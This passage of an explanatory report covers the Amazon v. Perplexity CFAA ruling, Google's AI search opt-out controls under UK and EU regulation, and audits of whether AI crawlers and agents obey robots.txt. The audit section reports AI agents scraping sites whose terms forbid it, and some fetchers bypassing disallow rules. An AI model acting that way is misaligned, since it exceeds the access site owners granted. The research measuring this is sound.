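Several defenders of open access supported Perplexity. Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a separate brief that the institute and the ACLU filed against Amazon's broad reading of the law.

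On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It asked a different question from Chesney's: who had accessed Amazon's computers at all? Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) goes through the court's answer, which depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
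2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page, with the customer's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers reply with the next step, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out that step in the customer's browser.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed them directly. It also found that Perplexity hadn't accessed them through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or a company, and the assistant is neither. They concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, because that law also applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

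The court was also cautious because ambiguity in a criminal law normally counts in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Comet access their own accounts. The judges added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

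Courts reached different results in two earlier cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the judges mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed the site. In another case, a district court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray notes that Comet does more than that extension, but that the company's servers did not contact the website directly with either product.

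Perplexity compared the assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon said it did far more than passively display pages as a browser does. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court didn't choose between these descriptions. So although Perplexity won, the judges didn't adopt the general argument that an AI agent is just another browser.

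### Amazon turns to contract

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their sites. The court denied the request on September 10.

In a footnote, however, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

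According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals ruling rested on an account of which computers contact which, so the accusation could matter a great deal if the disputed statement was part of that account and Amazon can prove it false.

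That complaint is the latest reported step. As of December 2026, the case is back in the district court, no known injunction keeps Comet out of the store, and there is no reported decision on the contract claim.

Amazon has meanwhile gone back to technical blocking. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either, so Amazon evidently has another way to recognize it. Few websites have Amazon's resources for detecting such agents.

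A contract claim could also reach the customers, because they accept Amazon's conditions. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, sees a problem whether or not such conditions are enforceable. If websites can enforce whatever terms they like, people may breach a contract by using ordinary tools without checking every site's conditions. But Amazon made it clear that it didn't want these agents in its store, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support that choice.

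### What the ruling means for public pages

The Ninth Circuit ruled on accounts behind a login, and robots.txt played no part in its reasoning. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether user fetchers must obey the robots.txt file of a newspaper whose articles are openly available. The CFAA was already of little use to such a newspaper in the western states, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), according to Ropes & Gray's summary, that scraping publicly available data isn't access "without authorization".

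The two rulings leave the CFAA in roughly this position within the Ninth Circuit:

| | Agent in the user's own browser | Fetcher or agent on the operator's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Public page | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) |
| Page behind a login | The user accesses it, if the agent works like Comet | Open, with *Power Ventures* as a warning |

ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User belong in the right-hand column, because their operators' servers request the pages. The reasoning that helped Perplexity doesn't cover them, but that probably doesn't matter on a public page. The position of hosted agents such as Google-Agent and Claude-Agent is less certain if they enter a customer's account. Ropes & Gray says that a design in which the agent contacts a website directly "may yield a different result".

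A website owner can still win a contract claim when a CFAA claim fails. LinkedIn eventually won against hiQ because hiQ had broken its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. But a contract claim would be harder for a newspaper than for LinkedIn or Amazon, whose users agree to terms when they open an account. Someone who reads an open article, or sends an assistant to read it, may never have agreed to anything. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide claims for interference with property or business or for circumventing technical protections, and copyright is a separate question.

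Wilson Sonsini concludes that AI companies should avoid connecting their own servers directly to the websites their tools visit. If companies follow this advice, more agents will run in users' own browsers, where they need no bot name and can easily pass for people. Website owners would then have fewer bot names to list in robots.txt, even for companies that would have obeyed it.

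## Google: one crawler, several uses

Google gives website owners fewer bots to choose between than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the Google Search index, which Google uses for both ordinary results and AI-written answers. The main AI features are AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. In June 2026, 9to5Google reported that, according to Google, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion.

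Google uses Googlebot to fetch pages for both its ordinary search results and AI Overviews, so a newspaper that blocks the crawler to stay out of AI Overviews also leaves the ordinary results. Google offers separate settings for how it uses a page after Googlebot has fetched it. These include Google-Extended, a control token from 2023, and the Search generative AI control, a switch that Google began offering in June 2026.

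### How a block on Googlebot spreads

An owner who disallows Googlebot may lose more than Google. The block also applies to Brave and therefore affects Claude's searches, as Fox notes. Suppose a newspaper wants nothing to do with Google's AI answers but is happy to appear in Claude's:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Allow: /
```

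When someone asks Claude about the day's news, Claude searches through Brave and may not find the newspaper, even though the file allows Anthropic's bots by name. Claude-User could still open an article if the user pasted its address. It isn't clear how much visits from Claude-SearchBot would help Claude find the newspaper.

The newspaper could also disappear from Siri and Spotlight, because the file has no group for Applebot. Adding one would solve that, but the newspaper would have to readmit Googlebot to get back into Brave.

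### What Google-Extended covers

Because Google-Extended is a control token, it never appears in a server log. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, sets out the two uses that Google's documentation listed in September 2026:

- Training future Gemini models for Gemini Apps, which is Google's AI assistant, and for the version of Gemini that Google sells to developers through its Vertex AI service.
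- Grounding answers in Gemini Apps and in a Vertex AI feature called Grounding with Google Search.

If the newspaper disallows Google-Extended and someone asks the Gemini app about today's article, Google should not pass the article to the model. If the same person asks Google Search, an AI Overview may still draw on the article, because Google treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Search. Disallowing Google-Extended does not affect the newspaper's ranking in ordinary search results.

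Owners can apply the token to part of a site. Google's example allows access to one archived page in an otherwise blocked directory, so a newspaper could offer Gemini its back issues and withhold current reporting. But unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't let owners refuse training while allowing grounding in Gemini.

Google originally described the Google-Extended token vaguely, as a choice about whether a site would "help improve" Bard (now Gemini) and Vertex AI. In April 2025, it rewrote the description to name training explicitly and add grounding. Some owners who used the token before then may not have realized that it also affected live answers.

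### Leaving AI answers but staying in search

Until June 2026, website owners who wanted to limit AI Overviews had to use Google's controls for snippets, the short text beneath search results. Adding a nosnippet tag to a page stops Google from showing that text and from using the page's content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The max-snippet tag limits the snippet's length, and data-nosnippet marks passages that Google must leave out. These controls are precise, but they also make the ordinary search result less informative, and readers may be less likely to click on a bare headline.

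The new control avoids that trade-off. Google announced it on June 3, 2026, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. It is in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, under Settings and then "Search generative AI". Owners can include their site, which is the default, or exclude it. Search Engine World's *Google Webmaster?* lists a third option, inheriting the setting of a parent property. A property is a site, or part of one, that the owner has registered in Search Console. The third option suggests that an owner could register one directory separately and give it a different setting.

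Excluding a site removes its text and links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, so the site gets no visits from those features. Google says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. It began applying owners' choices on June 17, according to Search Engine Journal, and changes generally take a few days to take effect.

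| Control | Where the owner sets it | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow Googlebot | robots.txt | Google can't read the page but may list its address | Google can't read the page |
| noindex | Page code | Page disappears | Page disappears |
| nosnippet | Page code | Page appears without a description | Google can't use the page's text |
| data-nosnippet | Passage in the page code | Google leaves the passage out of the description | Google can't use the passage |
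| Google-Extended | robots.txt | No effect | No effect on whether the page appears |
| Search generative AI control | Search Console | No direct effect | Text and links disappear |

A newspaper that wants to appear only in Google's ordinary search results needs two controls. The Search generative AI control keeps its content out of AI answers in Search, and Google-Extended covers the use of its content in Gemini and for training. Google has also agreed to honor a shared robots.txt signal against training, but Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that there is no equivalent signal for search.

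Google first gave the new control to some site owners in the UK and promised to extend it worldwide after testing. By August, owners in other countries, including the US, reported seeing it, according to Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls rolling out beyond the UK*. At that point, some accounts still lacked it.

### What it costs to opt out

On the day it announced the control, Google also introduced reports on how sites appear in its AI features. The reports counted impressions (the times Google showed a link to the site) but not clicks. An owner could see that AI Overviews had shown the site's links 50,000 times, but not whether this had brought 5,000 readers or 50. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* (Southern, 2026) noted that owners needed the click data to decide whether to opt out.

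Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that on December 1, 2026, Google began showing sites worldwide their clicks and click-through rates (the share of impressions that lead to a click) from its AI features. Google said that these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week" and that half of the sites with daily impressions in them get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall.

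In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports that most of the sites checked had a lower click-through rate in the AI features. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales says these sites aren't a fair sample of the web, so the finding doesn't disprove Google's claim.

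So the original complaint is out of date, but the new figures still don't show how much traffic a site would gain or lose by opting out. Suppose the newspaper gets 10,000 visits a month from ordinary results and 500 from AI features. If it opted out, it would lose those 500. Some people who would have been satisfied with a summary of its article might click on the ordinary result instead, but the newspaper can't estimate how many from the reports.

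The number may well be small, because a newspaper that opts out removes only its own content from the AI Overview. Google can still write one from competitors' pages and show it above the newspaper's link. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* cites research in which click-through rates fell by 34.5% to 54.6% when AI summaries appeared. A site that opts out alone can't expect to recover that loss.

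In August, NewzDash, which sells news-visibility tracking to publishers, found that Google was placing its Top Stories carousel inside some AI Overviews in the US. Search Engine Journal warned that news sites that opt out of AI answers could therefore be opting out of Top Stories too.

### What the UK requires of Google

Google developed the control under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. On October 10, 2025, the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. On January 28, 2026, it proposed rules on publishers' content, and Google said in March that it was working on an opt-out. The CMA published its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on the same day Google announced the control.

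The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the legal text. A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web, so a hobbyist's blog counts as much as the BBC. Google must:

- let publishers withhold content that it collects for search from both the training and the grounding of its AI, inside and outside Search;
- make the control on grounding in Search work for single directories and single pages;
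- not try to get around a refusal by acquiring the content from another source;
- explain how it uses the content and what each control does, and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI features;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a way for users to reach them;
- not penalize publishers who opt out, for example by ranking them lower.

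These obligations cover what Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. A newspaper in Ohio can use them to keep its articles out of AI Overviews shown in the UK, but they don't require Google to respect the same choice in the US.

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how it interprets the rules, though Google may comply in another way if it can justify doing so. The CMA expects Google to expand Google-Extended to cover training, including fine-tuning, of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Google doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned. Publishers who opt out should keep their snippets, which they would lose if they used nosnippet.

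The CMA also expects Google to give publishers a way to identify individual visits that come from AI features. Publishers could then use their own analytics to see whether those visitors read on, subscribe or leave immediately.

Google may not knowingly pay someone to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use a copy from an open-source dataset if the dataset's creators obtained the content legally. Many publishers objected that this exception could make opting out ineffective. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to everyone, and that its rules concern content Google collects through search.

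### Google's objections and the timetable

Google argued that page-level controls would force it to crawl pages repeatedly, raising costs for itself and publishers. It also said they would make AI answers inconsistent for users. Two publishers replied that Google could simply add another tag like those it already supports. The CMA found no evidence that more crawling would be necessary. Google later accepted that page-level controls were feasible but said it needed nine months.

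Google warned that a control on fine-tuning could make search ranking worse. It also uses some of the fine-tuned models to judge how relevant a page is, so a model that had never learned from a publisher's pages might judge them badly. The CMA thought Google could limit this risk and expected no significant effect on quality, partly because Google already has a large index. Google later said that it didn't expect to need an additional control to comply.

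Publishers also asked for separate choices about training and grounding outside Search. Google called this a "free-riding" problem because publishers could accept the traffic from grounded answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. Google's argument has some merit, although OpenAI offers publishers this choice. The CMA didn't require Google to offer it. It also rejected requests for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode, saying that too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose.

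Most of the requirement took effect on December 3, 2026. Google must also offer page-level control from March 3, 2027. The requirement lasts until October 10, 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes it. Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know how well the rules work.

Even if Google complies fully, some publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticized the draft rules more broadly for not addressing the causes of Google's market power. The CMA believes that the ability to refuse will help publishers negotiate payment. It says it will work on further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if needed.

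### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case on December 9, 2025, after complaints from the European Publishers Council and the German rights group Corint Media. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) describes two possible abuses. Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators. It may also have given itself privileged access to their content and so put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

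The complaint about Google's treatment of publishers is that it used their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment and without letting them refuse. The Search generative AI control now lets at least some of them refuse. It doesn't settle the question of payment or undo anything Google did before June 2026.

The Commission has so far imposed no obligations on Google comparable to the UK's. It said it would treat the case as a priority, but the investigation has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to the CMA's decision, and no outcome has been reported as of December.

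### Should Google have to run separate crawlers?

Many publishers instead asked the CMA to require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The BBC, the Guardian's publisher and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, preferred this to better settings. So did Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots and would have more to offer its customers if Google's AI crawler had its own name.

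If Google used a separate crawler for AI, a website owner could see in the server log how often it visited and use this when negotiating a license. The owner could also refuse the crawler at the server, or charge it through one of the marketplaces that sell bots access to websites. Several respondents said separation would make it easier to check what Google was doing, and some didn't trust Google to apply a setting correctly to pages it already had.

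The CMA concluded that improved controls and separate crawlers would be about equally effective. To follow its reasoning, suppose Google created a crawler called GoogleAIBot, and a newspaper that wanted to appear in search but not in AI answers blocked it. Googlebot would still fetch every article for the search index, so the newspaper would have to trust Google not to use those copies in AI Overviews, much as it has to trust OpenAI with the copies that OAI-SearchBot makes. With either approach, someone has to inspect Google's internal systems, and the CMA, unlike a publisher, has legal powers to demand information.

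I think this answers the argument about trust, at least for sites that want to stay in search.

It is less useful to publishers who want the log data. The CMA thought the engagement figures Google must now provide are enough for a publisher to decide whether to opt out. That may be true, but the figures don't show how often Google collects a page for AI.

The deciding issue was cost. Google called separation an extreme remedy that would disrupt search and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft, which also runs a search engine, thought it disproportionate too. Publishers replied that a second crawler would barely affect their servers and that Google already runs several. The CMA answered that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index, and that Google's other crawlers are a poor comparison because they crawl much less. According to figures it cited for May 2025, Googlebot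 made about 50% of all web crawls, Google's image crawler 3.3% and its remaining crawlers 4.3%. If a new AI crawler were as active as Googlebot, total crawling on the web would rise by about half. This is roughly an upper bound, since an AI crawler might not need to return to pages as often.

The CMA's comparison relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which some respondents doubted. They said Google had assumed it would need to duplicate much of its infrastructure. The CMA replied that even with less duplication, the extra crawling alone could make separation the more expensive option.

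Sharing infrastructure would also weaken the case for separation. If Google stored the pages from both crawlers together, it could mix them up as easily as it can now. Keeping two complete collections apart would give publishers a stronger safeguard, but it would also cost the most.

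## What audits of robots.txt compliance have found

To test whether bots obey robots.txt, researchers publish a file with known rules and check the server's log for bots requesting pages that the file closes to them. Each such request is a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator accepts that the rule applies. Tests since 2024 have fairly consistently found that the large AI companies' training crawlers stay out of pages closed to them. There is less evidence about search crawlers, and much of the evidence about user fetchers points to bypasses. Figures from companies that sell bot-management services imply bypass rates from 1.5% to 42%. The range is wide largely because the companies count different things.

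### The two main experiments

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt barred all bots with a wildcard rule, and the other's barred AI bots by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and recorded which bots visited from September 2024 to March 2025. In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants to open pages on the sites. Any page request from an AI bot counted as a bypass. But new sites attract few visitors, and 12 of the 21 AI bots on the researchers' list never came during the six months. Their absence doesn't show that they obey robots.txt, because they may not have found the sites.

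Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied bots on a busy site at their university. They recorded how bots behaved under the site's ordinary robots.txt file in January 2025, then put up three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the second asked them to visit only one directory, and the third asked them to stay off the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines. The site had more than 110,000 visits under each version.

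Each bot received a score from 0 to 1 for each version. Under the complete ban, the score is the share of the bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch. A bot that fetches only robots.txt scores 1. Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret because they depend partly on how often a bot fetches robots.txt. If two bots each fetch one banned page, the one that fetched robots.txt nine times scores 0.9 and the one that fetched it once scores 0.5.

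| Bot | Main job | All but one directory closed | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Amazonbot | Several | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot | Several | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot | Search | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT-User | User requests | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Across all groups of bots, the average score fell from 0.62 for the delay to 0.31 for the partial ban and 0.26 for the complete ban. But AI training crawlers and AI assistants did best under the complete ban, with group scores of 0.77 and 1.00. The low average is due more to groups like headless browsers (browsers that run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers), which scored 0.01.

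### Training crawlers

GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt in both experiments. They visited Liu and colleagues' small sites and followed the rules, and they requested nothing but robots.txt during the university's complete ban. Common Crawl's CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent also obeyed, though the results for them come only from the first experiment. Bytespider disobeyed in both experiments. It read robots.txt on the small sites but took pages anyway, and its compliance score at the university was almost zero.

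GPTBot's low score under the partial ban is harder to explain. It changed its behavior significantly when the rule appeared, but more than two thirds of its requests were still for closed pages. The order of the tests may be part of the reason, because the partial ban came right after a file that left most of the site open. A bot that was slow to respond to the change would have requested many closed pages at that point, and fewer by the time the complete ban arrived. GPTBot may also have incorrectly parsed a file that combined a general ban with one exception. An owner who wants to be safe can close the whole site to GPTBot, which worked in both experiments.

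A third study, *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* by Cui, Zha and colleagues, seems to contradict these results. The researchers collected 582,281 robots.txt files and examined the rules for 18 AI bots. Those files show only what website owners asked for, so the researchers ran smaller tests to find out whether AI companies had complied. One test looked for restricted text inside the models.

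One audit used 2,622 distinctive sentences from sites that disallowed the relevant training bots. It gave a model one sentence from an article, asked for the next one, and measured how closely the answer matched the original. It reports 382 close matches for four closed models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, although the figures in its table add up to 305. It found another 83 in three open models.

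These matches don't show that a crawler broke a rule. The sentences used to test the closed models date from before May 10, 2023, months before OpenAI announced GPTBot and Google announced Google-Extended. Site owners could not yet refuse either name when the articles appeared, and a company may have copied the articles before the owners refused. The prompts for the closed models also listed words from the real next sentence that the answer had to contain, which makes a close match easier. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that text can also reach a model through a license or someone else's dataset. At most, the test shows that models can reproduce text from sites that later refused training.

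### Search crawlers

Liu and colleagues write that OAI-SearchBot visited their sites and followed robots.txt, but their summary table leaves its result blank. Amazonbot, which serves several purposes, followed robots.txt in both experiments. None of these studies reports a result for Claude-SearchBot.

Kim and colleagues give AI search crawlers as a group a score of only 0.35 under the complete ban. This is weak evidence of widespread disobedience because the group includes Applebot, which scored 0.04 and was one of the busiest bots in their logs. The university's file named Googlebot but not Applebot, and Apple's current policy in that case is to follow Googlebot's rules, which left almost the whole site open. If Apple applied the same policy in early 2025, Applebot was following Apple's published policy. The researchers counted its requests as violations because they applied the wildcard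 rule, as RFC 9309 specifies.

That explanation does not apply to PerplexityBot, at least for this file. Its compliance score was 0.90 when robots.txt left one directory open and 0.20 when it closed that directory too. The crawler may have mostly been reading the open directory and continued after it was closed.

An operator may keep using pages its search crawler has already collected, even if the crawler now stays away. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site showed different details to each visiting bot. For example, one bot might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said "Los Angeles", the researchers knew which bot had supplied the page.

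The sites stayed open for two months. The researchers then took ten of them offline and blocked all bots from the other ten in robots.txt, and questioned the chatbots again after one and two weeks. Of the 18 chatbots that had returned details from the sites, 12 still did so for both the offline and the blocked sites. No bot can fetch a page from an offline site, so these chatbots must have had stored copies. They could have used stored copies of the blocked sites too, so the result doesn't show that their crawlers ignored robots.txt.

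Two weeks after the ban, ChatGPT was still giving details that the sites had shown only to OAI-SearchBot, although OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust. The bot may not have returned to such obscure sites to read the new rule, and popular sites may well disappear faster. But the owner of a small site who wants it removed from ChatGPT's answers may have to wait much longer than a day. Only DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, stopped using both the closed and the offline sites.

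### User fetchers

Researchers have tested ChatGPT-User more than any other user fetcher, and its behavior has changed.

| Date | What robots.txt closed | What ChatGPT-User did | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Whole site | Read the file and stayed out | Liu and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | All but one directory | Made 87% of its requests to closed pages | Kim and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Whole site | Requested only robots.txt | Kim and colleagues |
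| March 28, 2025 | One directory | Read the file, then fetched a page from the closed directory | Cui and colleagues |
| September–November 2026 | Nothing | Never requested the file | Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* |

In the tests up to March 2025, ChatGPT-User obeyed complete bans but ignored partial ones. OpenAI may have handled partial rules badly, although four tests are too few to be sure. By autumn 2026 the bot had apparently stopped reading robots.txt, which fits OpenAI's change of wording in December 2025. But in the March 2025 log, ChatGPT-User was already breaking some rules.

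Cui and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Billboard. Its average accuracy ranged from 36% to 60%, depending on the site, and they took the correct answers as proof that it had accessed the sites. But ChatGPT could have found at least some of this information elsewhere, since other sites repeat music charts and prices.

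In the most recent tests, from 2026, Chen and colleagues ran two websites and asked AI services questions about pages there. They gave each service its own version of a page's address, so they could link each page request to a service without relying on the name the bot sent. Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User, and none that they could attribute to xAI's fetcher.

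Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers don't read robots.txt. They conclude that the two companies don't honor the file, but their tests couldn't show this directly because both test sites allowed every bot everywhere, so there was no rule to break. A bot that never reads the file can obey it only if another part of the company passes on its rules. The tests also found that Claude-User reliably reads the file, but they couldn't show whether it obeys. The evidence that it does is Anthropic's promise and Willison's informal test from 2025.

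xAI's fetcher presents another problem for owners. It identifies itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, and it made a median of six requests per question from thousands of different addresses. An owner has no bot name to disallow.

The researchers also tested ten consumer apps. One requested robots.txt before fetching its first page, five did not, and two never fetched a page. The other two cases were unclear.

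AI assistants can also fetch web pages through other companies' crawlers. ChatGPT's store offers apps by outside developers, and some of these apps use their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues found 23 such crawlers behind the 5,000 most popular apps. Twenty never requested robots.txt, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug. Only one read and obeyed the file. A rule that disallows ChatGPT-User doesn't apply to any of these crawlers, even though people use them through ChatGPT.

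Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt in the same test, but the researchers never saw it use Meta-ExternalFetcher, Meta's documented name for user requests. It visited as FacebookExternalHit or as Meta-ExternalAgent, the training crawler's name. At that time, an owner who disallowed Meta-ExternalAgent to refuse training might also have blocked requests from Meta's users, while a rule for Meta-ExternalFetcher might have had no effect. Meta may have fixed this since.

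### Why a bot may not request robots.txt

A crawler may be following robots.txt even if a site's log shows thousands of page requests and hardly any for the file itself. For example, a crawler that reads robots.txt each morning and reuses its copy all day, as RFC 9309 allows, could fetch 5,000 permitted pages after requesting the file once.

Chen and colleagues measured how long Claude-User keeps its copy of robots.txt by asking about a new page every ten minutes. It requested the file again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule may take about an hour to reach it. An auditor who expected it to request robots.txt before each page would wrongly conclude that Claude-User had skipped the check on most visits.

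A company may also read robots.txt from one computer and fetch the page from another, which is why the results for the two apps were unclear. Claude-User had requested robots.txt 51 minutes before the test of the Claude app, as part of a different experiment, so the app may have used that copy. A bot called facebookexternalhit made a request shortly before Meta AI fetched its page, but from a different address, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the two requests were related.

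For the same reason, Kim and colleagues' findings on how often bots check the file should be read with care. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers they studied requested robots.txt in every seven-day period. Their method appears to count a week without a request as a failure even if the bot didn't visit that week. User fetchers visit only when someone asks about a site, so they could easily fail this test without doing anything wrong.

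A cached copy of robots.txt is only a limited excuse. Chen and colleagues used new domains over about eight weeks, so if ChatGPT-User was working from a cached file, another OpenAI bot must have collected it. The clearest evidence of a bypass is a request for a disallowed page more than a day after the rule was posted. An auditor can identify such a request without knowing when the bot last read the file.

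AI agents can also read robots.txt and still scrape a site that prohibits scraping. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents would scrape such sites. The GPT agent fetched robots.txt in 100% of cases and the terms of service in 82.8%, but complied in only 14.2%. The violations seem to involve the sites' terms more than robots.txt. When agents gave a reason for scraping a site that prohibited it, the reason was that robots.txt allowed scraping about 70% of the time.

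### What the monitoring companies report

TollBit reported in *State of the Bots* (2026) that 30% of AI scrapes in late 2025 bypassed robots.txt, and that the rate for ChatGPT-User was 42%. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots and arranges licensed access to their pages, so it gains customers if publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough.

In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified page fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed, according to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot, from the search company You.com, each did so on nearly half of the sites that named them. The 15% isn't comparable with the earlier 30%, because the 30% covers AI scrapes in general and the 15% covers only page fetchers in Europe. PPC Land also doesn't make clear whether the 15% is a share of bots or of their visits.

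TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page, whether or not the operator has promised to follow robots.txt. This is a sensible way to measure what happens to publishers. But OpenAI's current policy says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so a high rate for that agent isn't evidence that OpenAI is breaking its policy.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time, based on data from more than 5,000 websites that use the company's products. Known Agents sells a service that writes and updates robots.txt files, so it benefits if website owners believe the files work.

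The two companies' figures may be compatible. Known Agents includes all kinds of bots, and conventional search crawlers and search-marketing tools make up over 40% of the visits it records. ChatGPT-User makes up only 3.3%. If 42% of ChatGPT-User's visits were bypasses, as TollBit's figure suggests, and every other bot followed robots.txt, bypasses would be about 1.4% of all bot visits. Known Agents would then report 98.6% compliance. This assumes that both companies are counting visits, which is unclear from Known Agents' short description ("How often bots follow robots.txt rules").

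### How one log gives three bypass rates

Suppose ten news sites combine a month of their logs. The visitors are TrainBot, IndexBot and FetchBot, the invented bots from the first section, and NewBot, a user fetcher so new that no site has a rule for it.

| Bot | Page requests | Requests for closed pages | Sites that disallow it | Sites it bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainBot | 5,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
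| IndexBot | 3,000 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| FetchBot | 1,500 | 900 | 5 | 4 |
| NewBot | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 4 different sites |

The site that IndexBot bypassed is also one of the four that FetchBot bypassed. A monitoring company could accurately report that 10% of requests (1,000 of 10,000) were bypasses, that 50% of bots (two of four) broke a rule, that 40% of sites (four of ten) had a bypass, or that FetchBot bypassed 80% of the sites that disallow it (four of five). TollBit gives the last kind of figure for ChatGPT-User.

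An AI company might object that robots.txt doesn't apply to user fetchers. Without FetchBot and NewBot, the logs contain 8,000 requests, of which 100 bypassed robots.txt. The share of requests that bypassed it falls from 10% to 1.25%, and the share of sites where this happened falls from 40% to 10%. The share of bots that broke a rule stays at 50%, or one of the remaining two.

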